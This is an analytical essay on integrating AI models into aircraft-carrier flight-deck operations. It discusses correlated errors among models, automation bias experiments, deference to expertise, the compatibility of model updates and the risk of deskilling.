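The shared mistakes came from students at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student also forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways. The students worked separately but still found the same parts of the problem hard.

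Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested N-version programming on only one small problem, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that other applications might give different results. When supporters of the method criticized the study, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism was inaccurate. NASA's Butler and Finelli raised a more basic problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A navy would have the same difficulty showing that two AI models fail together less than once in a million landings.

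Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They had five coding tools, running 23 models between them, write the same program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many agents made the same mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

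Voting still helped, cutting average failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of this gain came from cancelling out one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half the total. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Of all groups of three, 68 percent never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left nearly all the shared ones.

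*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result using solutions that twelve models wrote for 224 programming contest problems. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, that share fell below 30 percent. Varying the model helped much more than varying the programming language or prompt.

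### Language models that share mistakes

Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A navy that buys the best models available may therefore get less independence from having several suppliers than it expects.

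A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

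Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is really worth. The nine models came from seven families, and their task was to judge how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel's effective number of votes is:

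k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ, about 2.6, so even a hundred similar judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also concludes that adding judges cannot increase the evidence without limit if their errors stay correlated.

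Agreement among all nine models was much weaker evidence than it looked. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about one in eleven of those. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Some of these errors were matters of opinion, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many items on which people disagreed. People's errors are correlated too. Human panels in the same study were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by this measure, which is better than the models but still far from perfect independence.

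A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal the shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident when they gave the same wrong answer to a science question. The comparison covered only 46 questions and its result was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence by itself.

None of these studies tested models that identify aircraft from pictures, and nobody has published the correlation between the errors of two such models on a flight deck. It could be lower than for language models if one model used ordinary cameras and the other used thermal ones, but it could be high if both learned from the same few thousand photographs of one carrier, since they would have the same gaps in their training.

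### What handlers learn by updating the board

Independent information helps only if people use it to understand what everyone else is doing. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, called this "heedful interrelating." In it, people act as part of a joint task (contribution), understand how their actions connect with everyone else's (representation), and fit their own actions to what the whole operation needs (subordination). The "collective mind" of the title is this pattern of careful cooperation, not a separate mind belonging to the crew.

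In the Growler example, an operator who only copies a number from a screen is contributing. An operator with a good representation of the whole recovery also knows that a Growler is due and may question the setting. Weick wrote elsewhere that people can "run the group in their head" and take over a role that someone else has left. The same ability lets a ship's crew back one another up.

Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations* says that Weick and Roberts used carrier flight operations to illustrate their concepts. An illustration can make a theory convincing without showing how much the behaviour it describes reduces accidents, or whether a particular machine weakens that behaviour.

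The Ouija board is a good place to look for such an effect. A sailor who moves a model aircraft has to find out where the real one went, and may notice that it is now blocking an elevator. PATRIOT, the prototype that tracks aircraft with cameras, would update the board automatically. The handler would get a more current picture, but the crew might remember less of it if the screen failed.

Automation could also improve the handler's awareness. Sailors get tired of tracking aircraft by eye, and a crew that spends less time entering positions has more time to think about the next launch. Sailors other than the handler often enter the positions today, so the handler may already learn the layout mostly by looking at the board and listening to the crew.

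No published study has compared crews that update the board by hand with crews that watch an automatic one. The Navy could do so during training by hiding the board without warning and asking the crew to reconstruct it from memory. If the crews that update it by hand do much better, then moving the models does more than keep the board accurate. If the two groups do equally well, there is less reason to keep the manual work.

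### Different models

Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recommends building AI systems from ensembles of diverse models in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). The coding experiments partly support this, because voting removed the mistakes that only one program made.

Choosing models that write differently can help further. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing pairs of their responses together, since responses with shared patterns compress into a smaller file. They then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. After they corrected for chance, shared failure was 0.086 among the most different pairs and 0.167 among the most similar. Even the most different pairs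 shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. How much the models' answers differed in meaning was almost unrelated to shared failure.

The models also need different inputs. If spray covers a camera, even two very different models may misread the same picture. A second camera in another place would help with spray, and a thermal camera would help in poor light.

It also matters what the system does when the models disagree. A majority vote can overrule the one model that is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their answers differed. Carriers could do something similar, because the landing signal officer can order an aircraft to go round again. This uses fuel and delays the aircraft behind, and may not be acceptable if the aircraft is damaged or nearly out of fuel. Checking for disagreement also can't catch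 a mistake that both models make.

### A source without AI

The pilot's radio call, the flight schedule and the weight board that a sailor holds up before launch do not depend on a model. Comparing the model's label with one of these sources would catch mistakes that similar models share. In the Growler example, the tower would hear the pilot say "Growler" while the screen showed "Super Hornet". Software could check the label against the flight schedule automatically, using an ordinary list that engineers can inspect.

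The pilot's call and the schedule have to stay separate from the camera model. If the ship later used a speech recognition model to enter the call, or a language model to write the schedule, this second source could have AI errors too. Those errors might differ from the camera model's, but the crew would no longer know that they did.

An independent check also requires sailors. PATRIOT is partly meant to reduce the number of people needed for deck tracking, and the people it would replace are the ones who now see the aircraft for themselves. The Navy would save less money if it kept them, but removing them would eliminate part of the redundancy praised in the 1987 study.

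### People who see the raw data

A sailor who looks at the aircraft, or at the camera picture, has evidence that the AI model's label doesn't provide. But a sailor who sees the label "Super Hornet" first may then see a Super Hornet in a blurred picture. The check is more independent if the sailor identifies the aircraft before seeing the model's answer, and software can then point out any difference between the two.

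This makes the model a second checker instead of everyone's source. It can help even if the model is less accurate than the sailor, but it produces false alarms. Suppose the sailor misidentifies one aircraft in 1,000 and the model one in 100. In 1,000 landings, they will disagree about eleven times, and the sailor will be right in ten of those cases. A crew that hears ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the alarms. If the model were as accurate as the sailor, about half the alarms would be real. These rates are illustrative too, and the Navy would need to measure both before it could tell whether the alarms were worth having.

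The crew has enough time to compare identifications while an aircraft is still several minutes away, but very little once it is on final approach. They would have to do the comparison early and leave only a last look for the landing signal officer.

### When extra checks make things worse

Adding checks can also cause accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why more guards at nuclear facilities could mean less security. An added guard can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats the rest of the system, for example if the guard secretly helps attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect others to be watching. Managers may overcompensate, taking greater risks because they feel better protected.

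Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is better evidence that the effects are possible than of how common they are. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that the argument only proves that the number of guards needs careful thought, which Sagan also acknowledged. More guards might still be a large improvement.

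All three problems could appear on a flight deck. An extra model connected to the ship's displays could introduce a software fault that disables several displays at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Sailors on the arresting gear net might listen less carefully if they knew that software was listening too. PATRIOT's developers expect better tracking to let the ship launch more flights. If the crew uses all of the improvement to fly more, the deck may be busier without being safer.

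The risk is lower if the ship adds AI without removing any existing checks. Sailors would keep identifying aircraft and setting engines as they do now, and the model would run separately and only report differences. If the model failed or gave too many false alarms, the crew could switch it off and continue with a procedure they had practised that day. But once the Navy has reassigned the sailors who did the work by hand, switching off the model leaves the ship with fewer checks than it had before the AI was added.

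## Deference to expertise when nobody aboard is expert in the model

When a model's output conflicts with a sailor's judgment on a carrier, the person who decides which to act on depends on the situation and is often not the most senior one present.

### How authority moves

Rochlin and colleagues often found the ship run by the book, with constant orders and salutes, as they had expected, but flight operations worked differently. A senior staff officer suggested thinking of several "overlays", different ways of organizing the same people at different times. An officer might change roles many times in one day of flying.

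Rank governs routine matters, including who reports to whom, and changes little from day to day. Officers of the same rank compete for good evaluations, but each also benefits when the unit does well. The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague.

Officers plan the next day's flying mostly by arguing, in person and by phone. The mission, training, maintenance, weapons and parking make competing demands on the same aircraft. Each officer presses the others for support and resists requests that would make their own unit unsafe. A senior officer settles the matter by direct order only when they deadlock, which is rare.

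During launches and landings, decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem. *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), a book about high-reliability organizations, describes a case where this did not happen. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico lit a controlled fire to clear fuel from a forest. At three in the morning, with only six people left to hold a surprisingly active fire, the crew's leader asked for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher could not approve the request and had to wait for a supervisor who started at seven. The new crew arrived at eleven, and two hours later the fire was out of control. It eventually burned 235 homes.

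### The duty to stop

Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck must stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Superiors may review and criticize the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Roberts thought that similar rules would help on the navigation bridge, which is more formal. Investigators attributed the Truman's collision near the Suez Canal to poor communication on the bridge, which suggests that Roberts was right.

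The rule works partly because people can normally see the danger. A sailor only needs to understand, for example, that a jet is rolling toward a fuel hose. It makes no difference whether a person or a model planned the jet's move, so the rule should need little change when AI is introduced.

It helps less when the mistake is in a plan and nothing dangerous has happened yet, because the sailor has no moving aircraft to point at and has to persuade somebody.

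### A plan that looks wrong

Suppose the handler's crew uses a language model to plan where the aircraft will park after the evening's landings. A sailor who has been aboard for four months looks at the plan and thinks one row of fighters is wrong, but can't say why. One of those jets has a fault and cannot fold its wings, so it will take up more room than the plan allows and tractors will not be able to get past it to an elevator. The sailor walked by that jet in the afternoon but has not connected it with the plan.

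If the handler had drawn up the plan, the sailor could ask why that row was there. The handler might answer that six jets fit if their wings are folded, and somebody would probably remember the jet with the fault. The model can also give a reason when asked, but that reason may sound sensible without mentioning the assumption that matters, and a busy handler may accept it.

The sailor could turn to several people, and each of them knows something different.

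| Person | What they know | What they probably don't know | Likely wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who made the request | What the crew asked for and which data it entered | When the model tends to be wrong | None |
| Handler or chief | How decks get blocked, and this ship's habits | When the model tends to be wrong | Minutes |
| Data specialist ashore | Test results and reports from other ships | What is on the deck tonight | Hours, if the ship can communicate |
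| Developer | How the company trained and tested the model | Carrier decks, and often why this answer came out | Days |

The handler or the chief is the best person to defer to on a model's parking plan, because someone who knows decks can judge the plan without knowing anything about the model. By contrast, only someone who had read the maintenance logs could judge a model's summary of them.

None of the four is an expert in the model as Rochlin and colleagues use the word. They borrow a scale of skill that runs from novice to expert, on which experts rely on intuition instead of working through problems. Most officers reach at most the stage below expert, because the Navy moves them to new jobs. Their examples of experts are experienced pilots and senior chiefs, who have practised a small range of skills continuously for many years, and nobody has had that much practice with a model released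 last year.

To challenge the plan, the sailor needs several things from the ship:

- **Time.** The crew has to display the plan while changing it is still cheap, well before the first jet lands.
- **The model's inputs.** A list of each aircraft's faults, with the time somebody entered them, would show whether the model had been told about the wings.
- **Its limits.** Babick, a retired naval officer who now works for the AI company EdgeRunner, wants the Navy to train sailors to question a model as well as use it, including about what its analysis left out.
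- **Somebody who owns the plan.** A named person has to answer the objection, and "the software chose it" is not an answer.
- **Permission to object without a reason.** Otherwise the most fluent party wins, and that will usually be the model.
- **Another plan.** If rejecting the model's plan means cancelling flights, the sailor will be under pressure to drop the objection.

Vague doubts are worth hearing because early signs of trouble are often vague. *Managing the Unexpected* argues that organizations often have to respond strongly to weak signals, which is counterintuitive because people normally match their response to the strength of the signal.

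As an invented example, suppose that one plan in 50 has a serious mistake, and that sailors object to 60 percent of the bad plans and 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they would object to 12 bad ones and 98 good ones, so only about one objection in nine would be justified. If the chief spent five minutes on each objection, the reviews would take about nine hours, or 46 minutes for every bad plan caught. That seems worthwhile if the alternative is a locked deck. But so many mistaken objections could wear out the chief's patience, and the Navy's rule, which protects the sailor from punishment, can't make the chief pay attention.

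### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias, which led Patriot operators to accept their machine's output when it was wrong, produces what Kahn and colleagues call errors of commission and errors of omission. A handler who adopts the planner's bad row makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a blocked elevator because the planner did not flag it makes an error of omission.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only 10 or 7 seconds. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm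 or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a middling background and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. The finding would matter on a ship, because a short course on AI might move sailors from the least knowledgeable group to the middle one, which changed its answers most often.

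The evidence for that curve has some weaknesses. Participants who changed their answers weren't necessarily biased, since the advice was often right. Very few participants knew much about AI (only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly), so the high-knowledge end of the curve is uncertain. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, so most of them had little expertise of their own.

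Military participants did better in a later study. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were of similar age and had been to university.

| Measure | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
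| Changed to a wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to a wrong answer when the AI advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change when the AI advice was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to adopt a wrong answer. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. They suggest military education may be the reason but say their study cannot prove it. The civilians also took the test three years earlier than the cadets, when far fewer people had used a language model. The cadets are future Army officers with no experience of running a flight deck.

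Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was supposedly an AI or a person. The civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and relying more on tested advisers is generally sensible. But in this experiment the label did not indicate better advice, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. A sailor who trusts a model because the Navy has tested it is likewise relying on the test having resembled the job.

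### Rejecting good advice

Ignoring a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be just as harmful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the cruiser Vincennes as an example. They write that in 1988 its Aegis system had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement.

In the West Point study, both cadets and civilians failed to follow right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but the measure probably exaggerates how often they rejected right advice. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it should have been right in about half of them. The researchers count 229 rejections of right advice, which is nearly nine in ten of the rounds where it should have been right. The cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so they must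 often have agreed with the advice already and had no answer to change. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

It is hard to guess from these studies how large either error would be on a ship. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but says its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Participants in the aircraft experiments received a recommendation without an explanation. A language model adds a fluent explanation, which makes advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A deck planner that explains itself well could therefore be harder to resist than the imaginary algorithm in the experiments. Nobody appears to have run a similar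 experiment with a carrier's crew and a working language model.

### A right to disregard the model

The Navy could extend the halt rule so that no sailor is punished for ignoring a model in good faith. Without that protection, sailors take a personal risk when they trust what they see over the model, because if the model was right, there will be a log of exactly what they ignored. They risk less by following it, since many people will blame the software if it is wrong.

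The British Post Office is an extreme example of what can happen to people who contradict a computer. Kahn and colleagues describe how its faulty accounting system led it to wrongly prosecute 736 people who ran local branches. The system was not AI, but the Post Office found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

A general right to disregard the model goes too far, however, because ignoring a warning can be dangerous, while stopping a launch usually isn't. If a model predicts that a jet's wings will hit a parked helicopter, a sailor who dismisses the warning is choosing to carry on. A narrower rule would suit the flight deck better, allowing anyone to stop in response to a model's warning but requiring no one to proceed on its recommendation.

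Under this rule, if the model often raises false alarms, the deck will keep stopping and aircraft overhead may run short of fuel. Under missile attack there may be no safe action to favour, so the rule would suit parking and towing better than air defence.

Babick insists that when a commanding officer accepts a machine's recommendation, the officer is entirely responsible for the outcome. He worries that such deference will gradually become normal. But being accountable for a decision doesn't give an officer the means to judge it, and a captain who can't tell when a model is wrong may approve all its recommendations or reject them all.

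### Deciding before the answer appears

Having a sailor identify an aircraft before seeing the model's label is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research in which these functions reduced over-reliance. The ship would also have a record of each disagreement, with the sailor's identification made before anybody knew the model's answer.

The aircraft experiments show that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself to prevent people from adopting its errors. Every participant did this, and the civilians still adopted wrong answers in almost a fifth of the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiments can't show how much answering first helped.

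Committing to an answer before seeing the model's is easy when the task is to name an aircraft, but harder with a parking plan, because a crew that draws up its own plan every time saves no work by using the model. The crew could instead write down the few facts that any plan must respect, such as which elevator is broken, which jets launch first and which aircraft cannot fold their wings. Checking the model's plan against that list would take a minute or two and would have caught the mistake in the example.

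Explanations help under a similar condition. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A diagram of a parked deck probably meets this condition, but a summary of maintenance logs usually does not.

### Letting software find the expert

A model could also help by sending a problem to the right person. It might detect that a parking question depends on a hydraulic fault and alert the chief who repaired that aircraft last week. A system like this could have helped the Gettysburg's crew, because several sailors knew about the faulty IFF equipment and the new watch did not.

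The New Mexico fire shows how this can fail. The leader of the controlled burn had rated its difficulty on a scale he found online, which fire agencies used to decide who was qualified to run a burn. Somebody had posted the wrong scale, and nobody at the five federal agencies had noticed. According to *Managing the Unexpected*, he used it correctly and got a rating of low to moderate, when the right scale would have given moderate to high. He was qualified for an easy burn but not for a highly complex one, so the error left him in charge of a burn he was not trained to lead.

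A model that routes problems to people has to estimate how hard each problem is. If a wrong estimate keeps an alert from the chief who should see it, nobody is likely to notice, because the chief doesn't know there was anything to look at. A safer design would let the model add people to a conversation but never remove them, and sailors could still take a problem to anyone they liked. For known faults, a list that each watch reads to the next might work as well as a model and would be easier to check.

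### When the model knows more

If decisions should go to whoever has the most expertise, they may sometimes belong with the model. A program that tracks forty aircraft from several cameras could well be better at locating them than a tired sailor, and a language model can search a technical library faster than any chief. Deference to expertise was meant to stop crews from dismissing advice because it came from someone junior, and dismissing a model's output on principle because it doesn't come from a human would repeat that mistake.

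The nine-country experiment offers some support. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

People expect more from an expert than a good average score. A chief can explain a judgement when questioned, admit when he is out of his depth and notice when conditions are unusual. A model may do these things unreliably, so trust in it has to depend more on its track record.

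The record of the model's performance should compare it with the person who would otherwise decide, on the same job and with the same version of the model. Only the cases where they disagree can show which is better. Suppose the model and the chief disagree 20 times and the model is right in 15. If they were equally good, the model would be right in 15 or more of those cases only about 2 percent of the time. If they disagree on one case in twenty, collecting 20 disagreements would take about 400 cases.

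The cost of the mistakes matters as well as their number. If e is an error rate and c is the average cost of an error, the ship should defer to the model only when:

e(model) × c(model) < e(person) × c(person)

Suppose the model is wrong once in 200 cases and the chief once in 100, but each of the model's mistakes does three times as much harm because people notice it later. If one of the chief's mistakes does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per case is 3/200 for the model and 2/200 for the chief. The crew should therefore keep relying on the chief, even though the model makes half as many errors.

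Collecting this evidence would be practical for frequent decisions with quick results, such as locating a parked aircraft. It would be much harder for rare disasters, as the arithmetic of arresting gear settings showed. Parking plans are also hard to check, because when the chief rejects the model's plan, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The crew could replay rejected plans on the Ouija board or its laptop version, but a replay would reveal only the problems that somebody thought to include.

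A system's good record also changes how people use it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They also write that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016 and reported becoming so comfortable that he drove past his exits while dealing with emails and calls.

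The record that justifies deferring to a model comes from a period when people were still making their own decisions and paying attention. Once the crew defers, the chief's judgement may get worse, and the comparison between the chief and the model goes out of date. The crew could keep it current by having the chief decide a random share of cases, perhaps one in ten, before seeing the model's answer. That would take some time on every shift and would probably be the first task dropped in a busy week.

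## Continuous training with a component that changes

A carrier's crew never finishes training because its members keep leaving. About half the officers leave each year, and nearly the whole crew changes about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that a carrier has to rebuild its working environment from scratch about every eighteen months. This works because experienced people pass on what they know, and the machines fail in much the same ways from year to year.

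### How a crew that keeps leaving stays competent

Chief petty officers, who move between similar ships, hold much of this knowledge. Officers need them because the Navy trains its officers as generalists and many arrive new to both the ship and the job. A new officer rarely has more than a few weeks to learn what the previous one knew. A typical lieutenant commander is learning one job, training juniors and preparing for the next job at the same time.

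Sailors' tours don't follow the ship's schedule, so replacements arrive even in the middle of a deployment. This disrupts individual units, but it means a new sailor nearly always joins people who already know the work. Sailors also pass useful lessons between ships as "sea stories", and the air boatswains, who specialize in flight deck equipment, had recently formed an association that met every year to exchange papers.

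The system also loses knowledge. An officer who is good at one task may never do it at sea again, and individual improvements often disappear before they become routine. Rochlin and colleagues still attributed part of the ships' reliability to this turnover, because newcomers question old habits and chiefs have to defend them.

A major refit breaks this continuity, and the workup restores it. The crew spends many weeks just qualifying the deck to receive and move single aircraft, then many more gradually adding aircraft until it can run tight sequences of launches and landings. Each step lets sailors meet the problems of a slightly busier deck before the next adds more.

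The crew that had to finish its shortened workup during an ocean exercise got through it after the referees adjusted their evaluation to compensate. But officers and sailors were openly unhappy with their performance, and morale continued to suffer. The researchers also warned that the Navy is a "can-do" organization whose people are slow to admit they aren't ready. They suggested letting the final evaluations run into the start of the deployment if budgets had to shrink.

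### What training needs from a machine

Sailors can train on a machine if it stays much the same while they learn it, if instructors can reproduce its failures, if trainees find out whether they were right, and if somebody senior remembers how it has failed before. The arresting gear meets all these conditions. An aircraft's correct setting doesn't change from one watch to the next, an instructor can call out a wrong weight in a drill, and the chief has probably heard about a cable pulling out a tailhook.

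A language model file stored on the ship's own computers can stay unchanged. The model may still answer the same request differently on two occasions, and the text it reads changes daily as sailors add notes and reports. If the ship reaches the model over a network, the supplier can replace it.

A model's answers vary, so an instructor can't count on it to repeat a particular mistake in front of a class. The ship can fairly easily make up for this by saving each wrong answer with the request that produced it and showing both to new arrivals. The collection would resemble NATOPS, the flying manuals that record past errors, but each entry would describe only the version of the model that made the mistake.

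How soon sailors discover an error depends on the task. They will quickly notice a misplaced jet on the Ouija board, but a fault missing from a maintenance summary may stay hidden for months, and by then the sailor who approved the summary will have learned to trust such summaries.

No ship's crew can have long experience with a newly released model, but experience with the job itself does help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment shows that very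 experienced readers can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

### What an update does to a crew's expectations

As sailors use a model, they develop a sense of where it goes wrong. An update can raise the model's score but make that sense misleading.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game with paid online workers. An AI assistant labelled 150 objects, one at a time, as defective or not. A worker could accept the label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or get a guaranteed correct answer and earn nothing. The assistant was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who always accepted would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn the pattern in its mistakes, for example that it was wrong about blue squares.

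Halfway through, some workers got a new version of the assistant that was right 85 percent of the time. If it was wrong only in some of the cases the old version got wrong, such as small blue squares, workers earned more. If it was wrong in cases the old version got right, they did worse than workers whose assistant never changed, because they had to relearn the pattern of mistakes. Workers could have no expertise in the game's task, so they could rely only on their knowledge of the assistant, whereas a flight deck handler can sometimes use expertise to reject a bad plan without knowing anything about the model.

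The researchers measure an update with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

The compatibility score is the share of cases the earlier version got right that the updated version also gets right, so it is 1 if the update breaks nothing. In one test, retraining on more data improved the overall performance of a model that predicted deaths in hospital, but the compatibility score was only 0.40. The new version was wrong on 60 percent of the cases that the earlier version got right.

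An update with a high compatibility score can still cause a serious problem. Suppose a parking planner is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the crew has learned to recognize the 100 it gets wrong. An update raises the total to 940 with a compatibility score of 0.95. The new version fixes 85 of the old mistakes but gets 45 questions wrong that the old one got right. The planner now makes 60 mistakes instead of 100, but 45 of them are on questions the crew has learned not to check. These numbers are illustrative, and a real crew would never know the old mistakes so well.

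Current language models also lose some abilities when they gain others. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) put 900 test questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked each question 50 times to separate real changes from chance. In all nine comparisons, the newer model was reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. Where the total score rose, the newer model was still reliably worse on up to 8.3 percent of the questions.

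*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses when models judged search results, and concluded that a newer version is not a safe drop-in replacement for an older one. Minor updates within one generation were sometimes more stable. A crew would benefit from knowing in advance which answers an update would break, but the title of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) suggests that no single warning sign works everywhere.

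Users may not adjust to an update on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

The pace of updates makes relearning harder. Arresting gear stays in service through many crews, but the Pentagon's 30-day standard for new models allows an AI component to change much faster. A deployment in the 1980s lasted six to eight months, after a workup of many weeks. If a supplier released a new version every three months and a carrier installed each one, the crew would get two new versions during a deployment, six in the eighteen months it takes to rebuild the ship's routine, and about thirteen before the crew had turned over.

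Updates also interfere with how chiefs carry knowledge between ships. A chief who learned on one carrier that the planner ignores folded wings may warn the crew of the next about a mistake that ship's version no longer makes, and the crew will then watch for the wrong problem.

### Losing a skill that the machine has taken over

A crew must also be able to work without the model, which may fail or have to be switched off. Some of the most direct evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

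*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

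The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

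Changes in workload and patients, rather than lost skill, could explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Examinations that used the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. This could be because of the same changes, or because the doctors' skill had declined and the software made up only part of the loss. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

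*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
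| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the inexperienced doctors. After the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the software was removed than before it was introduced. The study was too small to rule out a modest decline in performance, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

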